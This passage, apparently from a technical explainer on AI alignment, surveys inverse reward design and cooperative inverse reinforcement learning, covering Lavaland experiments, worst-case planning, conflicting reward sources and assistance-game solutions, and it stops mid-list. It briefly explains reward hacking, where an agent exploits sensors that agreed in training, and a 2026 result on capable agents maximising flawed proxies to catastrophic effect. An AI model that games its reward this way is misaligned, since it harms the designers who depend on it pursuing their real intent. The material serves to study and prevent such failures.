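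Here $\tilde\theta$ holds the weights of the proxy, and $\tilde f$ is the average feature count of the trajectories the robot would follow in $\tilde M$ if it optimised that proxy. The product $\theta\cdot\tilde f$ is therefore the true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces. The number $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at picking proxies. In $Z(\theta)$, $\theta'$ runs over every proxy the designer could have written, and $f_{\theta'}$ is the average feature count each would have produced.

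### The normalising constant

As in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the robot must compute the denominator $Z(\theta)$, because its value differs between candidates. In an invented example, Alice could have written only two proxies, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it over the grass. She wrote the first, and $\beta=1$.

| Candidate | True reward, dirt path | True reward, grass | Numerator | Likelihood |
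|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers dirt | 2 | 0 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| Prefers grass | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| Prefers dirt, enjoys any outing | 10 | 8 | 22,026 | 0.88 |

The first and third candidates would lead Alice to write the same proxy with the same reliability, but a robot that used only the numerators would favour the third by about 3,000 to 1.

The likelihood's normalizing constant is a sum of two terms when there are two proxies, but an integral over infinitely many proxies when the weights vary continuously. The robot has to solve a planning problem to evaluate the integrand at each proxy. Statisticians call such a likelihood *doubly intractable* because the constant in Bayes' rule is intractable too, although that one cancels during sampling, as it did in PolicyWalk.

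Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In the one they call Sample-Z, the robot draws a finite set of proxies, plans once for each, and adds up the exponentials. They found that it helped to include the candidate $\theta$ itself among the proxies. A likely reason is that a random sample can miss every proxy that serves $\theta$ well, which makes $Z(\theta)$ too small and the candidate look too probable. (Their printed formula leaves the exponential off the candidate's own term. This looks like a slip, since every other term has one.)

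In the other approximation, MaxEnt-Z, the robot integrates over trajectories instead of proxies, and the likelihood becomes

$$\left(\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot\tilde f)}{\int\exp(\theta\cdot f(\xi))\,d\xi}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The fraction is the likelihood of one demonstration in a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. So the robot works out how it would behave on the training map under the proxy, treats that behavior as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers a reward from it. The more the robot trusts the designer, the larger $\beta$ is. This is only an approximation, because the integral includes trajectories that hardly any proxy would produce, such as wandering in circles.

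### What the training map leaves open

If the training map has no lava, every trajectory on it has a lava count of zero. The lava weight is then multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of $Z(\theta)$, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading Alice's reward function doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. The robot therefore doesn't treat the zero weight Alice gave lava as evidence that lava is safe, though it hasn't learned that lava is dangerous either.

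The same calculation applies to *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designer never intended. Suppose two sensors recognise the target and always agree during training. Their features are then equal on every training trajectory, so only the sum of their weights affects the likelihood. A proxy that puts all its weight on one sensor is equally good evidence for a true reward function that puts all its weight on the other, or half on each. When the sensors later disagree about a cell, the proxy gives the robot no grounds for relying on either alone.

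### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that used either approximation and then planned cautiously, measuring the share of runs in which each robot entered a lava cell.

In two simple conditions, the robot had ready-made terrain features. The side-effects condition included an indicator for lava that had never been active in training. The reward-hacking condition had three indicators from each of two sensors, and on the test map lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The proxy in both conditions was drawn at random.

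In two harder conditions, the robot had no lava indicator and instead saw each cell as 50 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but had forgotten that lava might exist. In one condition, the proxy was a linear regression fitted to 1,000 examples of those three terrains. In the other, a classifier labelled each cell as one of the three, and the proxy assigned rewards to the labels.

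The inverse reward design robots entered lava less often than the literal robot in the simple conditions, and the results with raw observations were similar. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier has three labels and none is for lava, so it sometimes labels lava as the target. Inference is also harder because the robot has to explain behaviour that comes from planning over the labels, which are a non-linear function of the raw observations. The robot must find a linear reward function that matches this behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it. Finding a matching function is considerably easier when the proxy is linear in the raw observations.

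This is decent evidence that the method detects unfamiliar terrain, but the outcome measure favors cautious robots. A robot that never left its starting cell would have scored perfectly, and the measure ignores how long the cautious robots' detours were. The experiment also used simulated designers, so it couldn't test whether people choose proxies as the model assumes.

### From a posterior to a plan

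The posterior alone would not have kept the robot out of the lava. As explained earlier, an agent that maximises expected reward and expects no further evidence needs only the mean reward, so its uncertainty does not affect what it does. If the prior on the lava weight is symmetric around zero, the mean weight is still zero after training, and the robot crosses the lava just as the literal robot does.

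In a constructed example, a strip of lava lies across a robot's direct route. The robot believes that crossing gives a reward of −10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. A detour gives a reward of −3. The robot can also ask the designer, which gives a reward of −1 and reveals the true reward for crossing.

| Plan | If lava is harmful | If it is harmless | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
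| Cross | −10 | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| Detour | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Ask, then choose | −4 | −1 | −1.6 | −4 |

An expected-reward planner crosses if it can't ask, just as it would if it was certain that crossing would reduce its reward by 2. When it can ask, it does, because the answer lets it take the detour only when it is worthwhile.

The robot in Lavaland could not ask, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made it plan for the worst case. It samples a set of reward functions from the posterior and picks the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across that set. In the example, a robot that plans this way takes the detour, and would do so even if it could ask, because asking has a worst case of −4.

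The robot's choice depends on how many reward functions it samples. If it draws only ten, there is an 11% chance that none of them penalises the lava, and then the robot crosses. With a hundred, it almost certainly takes the detour, and it would do so even if the probability of harm were 0.05, because a worst-case planner responds to any possibility in its sample regardless of how probable it is.

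In an initial comparison, the robot did better when it took the worst case separately at each step. Taking the worst case over the whole trajectory requires a single sampled reward function that is pessimistic about every type of cell, whereas the stepwise version can use a different sample for each type. But the stepwise version also makes the robot more cautious, so if it knows that exactly one of two strange terrains is dangerous, it will plan as though both were.

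### Worse than what?

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the programmer records the number of lava cells relative to the direct route, so that the count is 0 for crossing and −1 for the detour. If lava is harmful, this raises every plan's reward by 10, to 0 for crossing and 7 for the detour. If it is harmless, the rewards stay at 0 and −3. The robot's preference under each candidate reward does not change, and crossing still leads by 1 in expectation. But the worst case is now 0 for crossing and −3 for the detour, so a robot that plans for the worst case crosses the lava.

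The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so the designer must choose a baseline for the robot's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered three. If the starting state counts as zero under every candidate reward function, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average features from training count as zero, the robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered in training. The third option compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same reward function. The training average worked best in Lavaland, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

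*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) uses a less extreme form of caution. Its agent maximises a weighted average of its expected reward and its *conditional value at risk*, which is the average reward over a chosen worst fraction of cases. With equal weights and the worst tenth of cases, crossing the lava scores −6, the detour −3 and asking −2.8, so this agent asks. The method can also use an estimate of what an expert would have earned under the same reward function as the reference point for judging a policy. It works with continuous states and unknown dynamics, and needs no extra experience, because the agent scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward function.

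### Gold, colours and habitual errors

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this kind of caution has a drawback, because a robot that avoids whatever its designer never considered will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They expected that it would be better to use the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions.

The method also requires the candidates to include the true reward function or something close to it. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) violated this condition by giving simulated designers a true reward function that depended on products of features, while letting the robot consider only weighted sums. The robot became confident but planned poorly in new environments.

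Finally, the likelihood models a designer's errors as random. A designer who always forgets the same thing, or always overrates speed, makes errors that don't average out. Alice's omission is harmless to the inference only because the training map had no lava. If the training map had included lava, with a slightly shorter route through it, the robot would have taken her missing penalty as evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

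### One proxy for each environment

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same likelihood to make the designer's work easier. Tuning one reward function for many environments is frustrating because a change that fixes the agent's behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. They let designers write a separate function for each environment, multiplied the likelihoods, and planned with the posterior mean.

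In two user studies, 30 people tuned rewards for grid worlds and 60 tuned them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing a separate function for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one function for all of them. It also led to 69.8% lower regret (the reward lost by not planning on the true function) in new environments. So a posterior can help even a planner that maximizes expected reward, because the posterior's mean can be a better estimate than any function a designer wrote.

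The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With all five present, designers had to weigh them all at once anyway. Environments were harder to tune when few reward functions gave the right behaviour, but they led to lower regret because a designer who succeeds there has ruled out more alternatives. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path they were to produce, so the studies measure how well people translate a known goal into numbers, not whether they notice what they have left out.

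### Proxies that conflict

Multiplying likelihoods can give badly wrong results if one of the observation models is false. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) describe a woman who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may be saying so to impress her friends, or she may be giving in to temptation when she eats the cake.

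As an invented example, suppose her words have probability 0.9 if she wants toast, 0.001 if she wants cake and 0.05 if she wants fruit, while her behaviour has probability 0.001 if she wants toast, 0.9 if she wants cake and 0.05 if she wants fruit. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0009 for toast, 0.0009 for cake and 0.0025 for fruit. If the robot initially considers all three equally likely, it concludes with 58% confidence that she wants fruit, which neither her words nor her behaviour suggested.

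Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the robot should instead adopt a broader belief. Their algorithm looks for reward functions that fit behaviours between those the two sources recommend. In one example, an assistant must choose between flights of 9 hours for \$1, 5 hours for \$2, 2 hours for \$6 and 1 hour for \$9. One source puts nine times as much weight on time as on money, and the other does the reverse. Averaging the weights selects the \$2 flight and hides the conflict, whereas a belief under which any of the four flights could be best gives the assistant a reason to ask.

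If both sources favour the same behaviour, the robot should normally adopt it, so that it doesn't keep asking people about settled matters. But the more it trusts such agreement, the less protected it is when both sources share an error. The algorithm balanced these aims reasonably well in a toy environment.

### Asking the designer for more

Mindermann and colleagues replaced the single finished proxy with a series of small choices. A designer who picks the best function from a large set reveals only which behaviour is best in training. In their example, Alice tunes a flight-shopping program until it buys the right ticket, a \$7 direct flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one, and it later buys one. Mindermann and colleagues would instead offer her two reward functions that she would never have written. With one, the program buys a \$6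 overnight flight, and with the other, an \$8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice between them shows that she dislikes flying at night.

In simulations, small sets chosen at random led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five questions, and sets chosen to be informative lowered it further. This was the most favourable case, because the simulated designers answered according to the same formula, with the same $\beta$, that the robot assumed. Choosing between reward functions also cannot reveal the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, so the method would not have helped with the lava.

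He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let the robot choose the environments. They model this as a decision process in which the true reward weights are the hidden state, the robot acts by proposing another environment, and the designer's revised proxy is the observation. The robot proposes the environment from which it expects to learn the most about the weights, which tends to be one where the current proxy fails.

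They tested this with simulated designers and with robotics experts, on a simplified driving task in which a car merges into the left lane among other vehicles and obstacles. The car's behaviour in new environments improved faster than with other ways of choosing environments. Such a robot can show lava to the designer before deployment only if the simulator can produce it.

One version of the belief update probably makes the robot too confident. The designer revises a single proxy reward to suit all environments so far, but the robot treats each revision as independent evidence about all of them, so after five rounds it has counted the first environment five times.

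### Instructions and descriptions

Many more people give instructions than write reward functions. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models a speaker who chooses words according to the reward the listener will earn by acting on them. In its example, an expert teaches someone to gather mushrooms, either with an instruction that names a mushroom to pick or with a description that gives the value of a feature, such as "blue ones are bad".

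The best choice depends on the speaker's *horizon* $H$, the number of mushroom patches the speaker has in mind. The value of an utterance is the reward it leads to in the current patch plus $H-1$ times the reward it leads to in an average future patch. In simulations with nine kinds of mushroom, speakers who considered only the current patch often gave instructions or exaggerated, such as by overstating how good spotted mushrooms are when that led to the right pick. Speakers with a horizon longer than two used only descriptions.

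A listener who knows the horizon can invert this model, just as the Lavaland robot inverted Alice's. But the robot knew Alice's training map, while a listener rarely knows what a speaker has in mind. A listener who assumed a longer horizon when the speaker meant only the current patch did worse than one who took the words literally. Inferring the horizon together with the rewards removed most of that risk. The original method can fail in the same way, since a robot that is wrong about where its designer tested the proxy will trust it in the wrong places.

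### How much a fixed proxy must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward function a proxy must carry to be safe for a very capable agent to maximise. The proxy scores outcomes, which can be whole histories of what the agent observes. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the agent then learns how the world works and maximises the proxy.

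They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world, such as a robot with a randomly initialised controller, falls over and does little harm. An agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues an unrelated reward function may rearrange everything. Let $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the true reward in the second case, for the best such function. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between the two cases. The theorem states that a proxy can keep the agent's expected true reward at or above the threshold only if

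$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D\bigl(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V+\tfrac12\bar\sigma\bigr).$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy $\hat r$ carries about $r^*$. It can't exceed the length of the message, data set or code from which the designer built the proxy. On the right, $D(x\|y)=x\log_2\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-y}$ grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number $p$ is the average probability, over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. We divide by $p$ because any particular safe outcome is probably out of reach, and the proxy must therefore rank enough of them correctly for one to be attainable.

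How serious this is depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $\bar V+\frac12\bar\sigma=0.01$ and $p$ of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Replacing the 0.01 with $2^{-1000}$ raises the bound to only about 60 megabytes. By Marklund and colleagues' own analysis, $D$ depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to write down. Yet they reach a prohibitive figure for a coding agent by assuming that one outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the proxy must cover millions or billions of them.

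The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within classes of similar outcomes, and $p$ then refers to classes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, but their calculation assumes a deterministic world in which all outcomes in a class are equally attainable. In Lavaland, "reach the target over familiar ground" is a class that the robot can nearly always attain, even though any single route may be blocked, so $p$ is near 1 and the bound requires very little.

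Using Bayesian inference does not by itself exempt inverse reward design from the theorem. The proof starts with proxies that equal the expected true reward given the designer's message, and a robot that plans with the posterior mean uses such a proxy. A robot that plans for the worst case over a fixed set of sampled reward functions also gives every trajectory a fixed score. The cautious robot does well in Lavaland because outcomes there resemble one another, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would do well where they don't.

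Marklund and colleagues prove that weaker optimisation can help. For any limit on the information, however small, some proxy within that limit and some degree of optimisation together beat the best uninformed policy, provided that some uninformed policies that seem equally good in advance turn out better than others. The proof doesn't show how to find that degree. The other remedy they discuss is to let the agent keep learning what the designer wants, through feedback and questions, but they leave open when that would be enough. Continued learning removes the bound's assumption that all the information must arrive in advance, so the robot at the edge of the lava could ask the one yes-or-no question it needs answered.

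## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In the observation models so far, the person chooses words, actions or reward functions by a fixed rule, and the robot infers θ from the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the person a second player, who knows the robot is learning and can act accordingly. In their coffee example, someone who makes a cup as efficiently as possible while the robot watches is a poor teacher. They would do better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare supplies are, and tell it what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

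### The parts of the game

The model is a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, which later papers often call an *assistance game*. Its players are a human and a robot, and it has these parts:

- A set $S$ of world states, which both players see.
- A set of actions for each player, $A_H$ for the human and $A_R$ for the robot.
- Transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$, which depend on what both players do.
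- A set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters.
- A reward function $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, which the players share.
- A probability distribution $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ over starting states and reward parameters, which both players know.
- A discount factor $\gamma$.

A run begins with a random draw of the initial state and θ from $P_0$. Only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and the robot choose their actions at the same time, then see each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, but the robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen, so it can't use the rewards to infer θ.

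If a robot learns by watching a person that they want coffee in the morning, sharing their reward function means trying to get coffee for them, not wanting coffee itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate bonus for either. How much the human gains by teaching depends on the robot's belief, since explaining a recipe to a robot that already knows it is unnecessary. In an ordinary POMDP that treats the human as part of the environment, the human's behaviour can depend on the state and on θ, but not on the robot's belief.

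A conference referee who reviewed the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it strange that both players know the distribution of θ, and asked whether the human simply chooses θ. The referee suggested reading $P_0$ as the robot's prior over θ. Even then, the human has to know the robot's prior in order to predict what it will conclude from their actions.

### An imagined coordinator

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair maximizes expected total reward. When the members of a team see different things, finding the best set of policies is usually much harder than solving a POMDP. General algorithms take doubly exponential time, because each member must account for everything the others might have seen.

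Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, simplify team problems with private information by imagining a coordinator who sees only the information that all members share. The coordinator gives each member a rule that maps their private information to an action. Suppose two controllers see a shared binary signal, each also sees a private binary signal, and each chooses between two actions. Each controller can see four combinations of signals, so it has $2^4 = 16$ strategies, and the pair has $16\times16 = 256$. The coordinator sees the shared signal before choosing the rules, so each rule only has to map a private signal to an action. Each controller then has $2^2 = 4$ possible rules, which gives $4\times4 = 16$ pairs of rules for each value of the shared signal, or 32 in total.

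In an assistance game, the players share all their information except θ. The coordinator can therefore simply name an action for the robot, and gives the human a rule $\delta$ that assigns an action to every possible θ. When the human follows the rule and takes action $a_H$, the belief becomes

$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\; b(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta)=a_H],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the rule prescribes $a_H$ for that θ and 0 otherwise. The action rules out every θ for which the human would have done something else. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer assumes an observation model. Here it is part of the solution, because the coordinator chooses the rule partly for what it will reveal.

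This turns the game into a POMDP with the coordinator as its only agent. The hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, so there are $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states. In a general team problem, the hidden state would also include each member's private history, which grows at every step. An assistance game avoids this growth because its only private information is $\theta$, which never changes.

The coordinator knows exactly what the robot knows, so they have the same belief. An optimal POMDP policy needs only the belief, so there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot acts only on the current state and its belief. The human acts on the state, the robot's belief and θ.

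The coordinator doesn't have to exist. Its instructions depend only on what both players can see, so each player can work them out alone. These instructions include a rule for the human, which the robot can compute without knowing the true θ because the rule gives an action for every possible θ.

### Too many rules

The coordinator's problem has few hidden states but many actions. Each action pairs a rule, which assigns one of the human's $|A_H|$ actions to each value of θ, with one of the robot's $|A_R|$ actions. There are $|A_H|^{|\Theta|}$ possible rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows that a planner can find the optimal pair without searching through them.

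Suppose that the robot has a fixed plan $\sigma$, which specifies its next action $a_R$ and a further plan $v(a_H)$ for each action the human might take. A human who wants soup can then work out their best action without considering what they would have done if they had wanted a sandwich. The best rule therefore consists of the best action for each θ, found separately, and the planner compares $|A_H|$ actions $|\Theta|$ times. The value of the plan in each hidden state is

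$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=R(s;\theta)+\gamma\max_{a_H}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_R)\,\alpha_{v(a_H)}(s',\theta),$$

for rewards that depend only on the state and θ. This is the usual equation for a plan's value in a POMDP, except that the human's best response replaces a fixed observation model. The planner still has to search over the robot's plans, but it now considers $|A_R|$ actions at each step.

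Malik and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen, where a human and a robot prepare ingredients for a recipe that only the human knows. With two ingredients, each player has three options, which are to prepare either ingredient or to wait.

| Possible recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
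| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Extra ingredients slowed exact planning much more than extra recipes, because each added ingredient gives both players more actions. With three ingredients, the modified method took five seconds, while the standard one did not finish in two hours. For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues built the same change into approximate planners, and in one case solved a problem with about ten billion states.

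The equation also works for a human who makes mistakes if the planner replaces the maximum with a weighted average over the human's actions. The formula for noisily rational choice can supply the weights. A human who chooses this way still judges each action partly by how the robot will respond to it.

### Paperclips and staples

In the simplest case where a person should teach, each player acts once. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips alone. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot's prior for $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1.

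A human acting as an isolated expert maximises the value of their own two items. Two staples are worth $2(1-\theta)$, one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth $2\theta$. The expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. The expert makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, where all three options tie.

The robot will get no further evidence, so it only needs the mean of θ. If it sees two staples, θ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Making 90 staples is then worth $90\times0.75=67.5$, compared with 50 for making 50 of each, so the robot makes staples. By symmetry, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips. After seeing one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, compared with 45 for 90 of either item.

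A human who knows how the robot will respond can compare the totals for both batches:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | $51$ |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

One of each beats two staples when $51>92(1-\theta)$, which means $\theta>41/92\approx0.446$. It beats two paperclips when $51>92\theta$, which means $\theta<51/92\approx0.554$. The teaching human therefore makes one of each when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

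At $\theta=0.49$, the expert makes two staples worth 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. The teaching human makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot follows with a mixed batch worth 50, for a total of 51. Teaching reduces the value of the human's own output by 0.02 and increases the value of the robot's by 4.1.

Teaching doesn't change the robot's best responses. After two staples, the mean of θ is now about 0.22, and 90 staples are still best. After one of each, the mean is still 0.5. The teaching policy and the robot's policy are therefore best responses to each other, whereas the expert's policy is not a best response to a robot that expects an expert. People can thus have a reason not to demonstrate like experts even if the robot assumes they do, so a designer who assumes expert demonstrations should expect experienced users to violate that assumption.

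Averaged over the prior, the total is 69 with the expert and about 69.27 with the teacher. The gain is small because the two humans act differently only when θ is near 0.5. If the robot had known θ from the start, the average would have been only 69.28, so the robot can learn nearly everything that matters for its choice from the three possible demonstrations.

In this example, the result holds only because the players have different actions. If the robot had the human's three options, or the human had the robot's, the robot could copy the expert and do as well as if it knew θ. Teaching becomes worthwhile when the robot's choice depends on distinctions that the expert's choice doesn't reveal. That can also happen when the players have the same actions but the robot has to use them somewhere else.

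### Demonstrations on a map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this second case on a simulated grid. The human steers the robot for the first half of the task, starting from the middle of the grid. The robot then starts from a random position and moves by itself. The reward at each position is a weighted sum of features, each of which is strongest near its own centre. Both players know where the centres are, but only the human knows the weights.

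An expert heads for the highest reward and stays there. The robot learns where the peak is and little else, which doesn't help it much if it starts near a different patch of high reward. An instructive human visits several good areas. To generate such demonstrations, the experimenters chose the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

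Here $\phi(\tau)$ contains the trajectory's total for each feature, so the first term is the trajectory's reward. The vector $\phi_\theta$ contains the average totals the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and the second term penalises trajectories that would suggest different weights to the robot. The parameter $\eta$ sets how much reward the human will give up to convey θ to the robot.

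"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares expert and instructive demonstrations with 3 and with 10 features, using 500 random reward parameters for each. The robot interpreted both kinds of demonstration with the same inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and to more accurate estimates of the reward function and of the behaviour it implies. Both gains in accuracy were larger with 3 features, probably because there was less to teach.

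A further experiment varied $\beta$, which sets how rational the robot assumes the human to be in the noisily rational model. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. A robot that expects perfect behaviour predicts the same trajectory for many different weights, so the human can't show it which weights are right. If the robot expects some mistakes, it expects people to visit lesser peaks in proportion to their value, and the human can use such visits as signals.

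The simulated human knew exactly how the robot learned, so the experiment shows what a well-informed teacher could gain, not how people actually teach. Each human also gave only one demonstration, and a referee wondered whether that explained the advantage of teaching over expert demonstrations. Several expert demonstrations from different starting points would probably have revealed more of the map and reduced that advantage.

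Only the human adapted in that experiment. For the kitchen task, Malik and colleagues computed solutions in which both players adapt. In one example, the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot starts by preparing meat. A human who ignores the robot might begin a sandwich with bread or meat, and soup with any of the three ingredients, so the robot often can't infer the dish from their first action. In the optimal solution, the human starts on the tomatoes if they want soup and waits if they want a sandwich. Waiting would be a mistake for someone cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer which dish to make. With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal pairs always made the right dish, while pairs in which the human acted as an isolated expert failed up to half the time.

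### Two codes for the same message

Malik and colleagues argue that the human waits because starting on any ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. But if a human who wants soup always starts on the tomatoes, starting on the bread would identify a sandwich just as surely as waiting does, and the pair could still finish it. The game therefore has more than one optimal pair of policies, and the players can't work out from the game alone which one the other is using. If the human starts on the bread while the robot expects waiting, the robot sees an action that has probability zero under every θ, so its posterior under Bayes' rule is undefined.

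The main objection to treating an optimal pair of policies as a solution is that the reduction to a POMDP assumes someone can program both players, and nobody can program the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an optimal pair describes the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ. They leave open how two independent players would arrive at compatible policies.

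The office supplies show how much can go wrong. Suppose that the players reverse the meaning of the human's first batch, so that two staples mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make staples". This backwards code is also stable. If the robot uses it, a human who wants paperclips does best to make two staples, and if the human uses it, the robot does best to go along. The average totals for the various combinations, worked out here for illustration, are:

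| Human | Robot | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain code | Plain code | 69.3 |
| Backwards code | Backwards code | 68.3 |
| Makes two of the more valuable item | Ignores the human, makes 50 of each | 51.5 |
| Plain code | Backwards code | 24.8 |

The pair loses only 1 on average by using the backwards code if both players know it. If only the robot uses it, the pair does much worse than if the robot had ignored the human.

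In this example, the human's own two items give both players a reason to prefer the plain code. The assistive bandit offers no such reason, because repeating a request after a reward of 1 and switching after a 0 is no more informative than doing the opposite. With two arms, a robot that expects the opposite rule from the one the human uses mistakes every 1 for a 0 and every 0 for a 1.

Malik and colleagues tested mismatched pairs in a task with four recipes and three ingredients. When the human taught as in the optimal solution, with or without mistakes, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, averaged over robots trained to expect either a perfectly rational or a noisily rational human. When the human acted as an isolated expert, success fell to about 70%, and to about 40% if the expert made mistakes. The robots could therefore be somewhat wrong about the person and still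 usually succeed, but they relied on the person to teach. A very preliminary pilot study gave some encouraging evidence that real people teach this way.

### Coordinating by trial and error

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the players find a code through repeated play. In each of $T$ rounds, the human sees a parameter $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The parameter may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the model excludes a person whose wishes shift in response to what the assistant has done.

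Success is measured by *assistance regret*, the amount by which the players' total reward falls short of that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Finding the best pair is hard because the number of pairs grows exponentially, so the goal is a fraction $1-1/e$ of the best total, or about 63%. There is also a proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in the long run if RP and NP differ, which is a standard assumption in complexity theory.

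The fraction comes from treating the assistant's policy as a menu. For each action the human might take, the menu lists the assistant's response, as in "two staples gets you 90 staples". The human picks the best line for the current θ. Adding a line to a menu never helps more than adding it to a shorter menu containing only some of the same lines, because the longer menu may already contain something as good. This makes the menu's value a submodular function, and efficient algorithms can approximate the maximum of such functions to within a factor of $1-1/e$.

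To coordinate, the human works out a good pair of policies, one for each player, and follows their own. They rarely change this plan, which gives the assistant time to adapt. The assistant keeps a separate record for each human action, tries out responses and favours those that have recently earned more, without trying to infer θ. In the office example, an assistant that started with the backwards code would find that making staples after two paperclips earns little, and would try something else. The proof bounds the players' joint regret in terms of how often the human changes plan and how well the assistant adapts.

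The regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. It grows only like $\sqrt T$ if the players start with a shared codebook that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, because the human can then announce a new policy instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it. But such a codebook requires prior coordination, and it is an open question whether the players could achieve the $\sqrt T$ rate without one.

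These results describe growth rates and guarantee little for games of ordinary length. With three actions per player and 10,000 rounds, the two bounds are about 94,000 and 86,000 if their unspecified constants are 1, but no player can lose more than 10,000. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the bounds' dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

A more important limitation is that the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas in the 2016 game it sees only states and actions and has to interpret them. The 2026 algorithms therefore show how two players can settle on a code when the assistant gets reliable feedback about whether it understood. Each round is also a single exchange, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long tasks with one fixed θ to future work.

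### One round of best responses

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, take the isolated expert as a common starting point from which both players can reason. At each step of their game the human moves first, and the robot sees the move before it responds. The robot reasons through four imagined players:

1. A human who ignores the robot and acts as a noisily rational expert.
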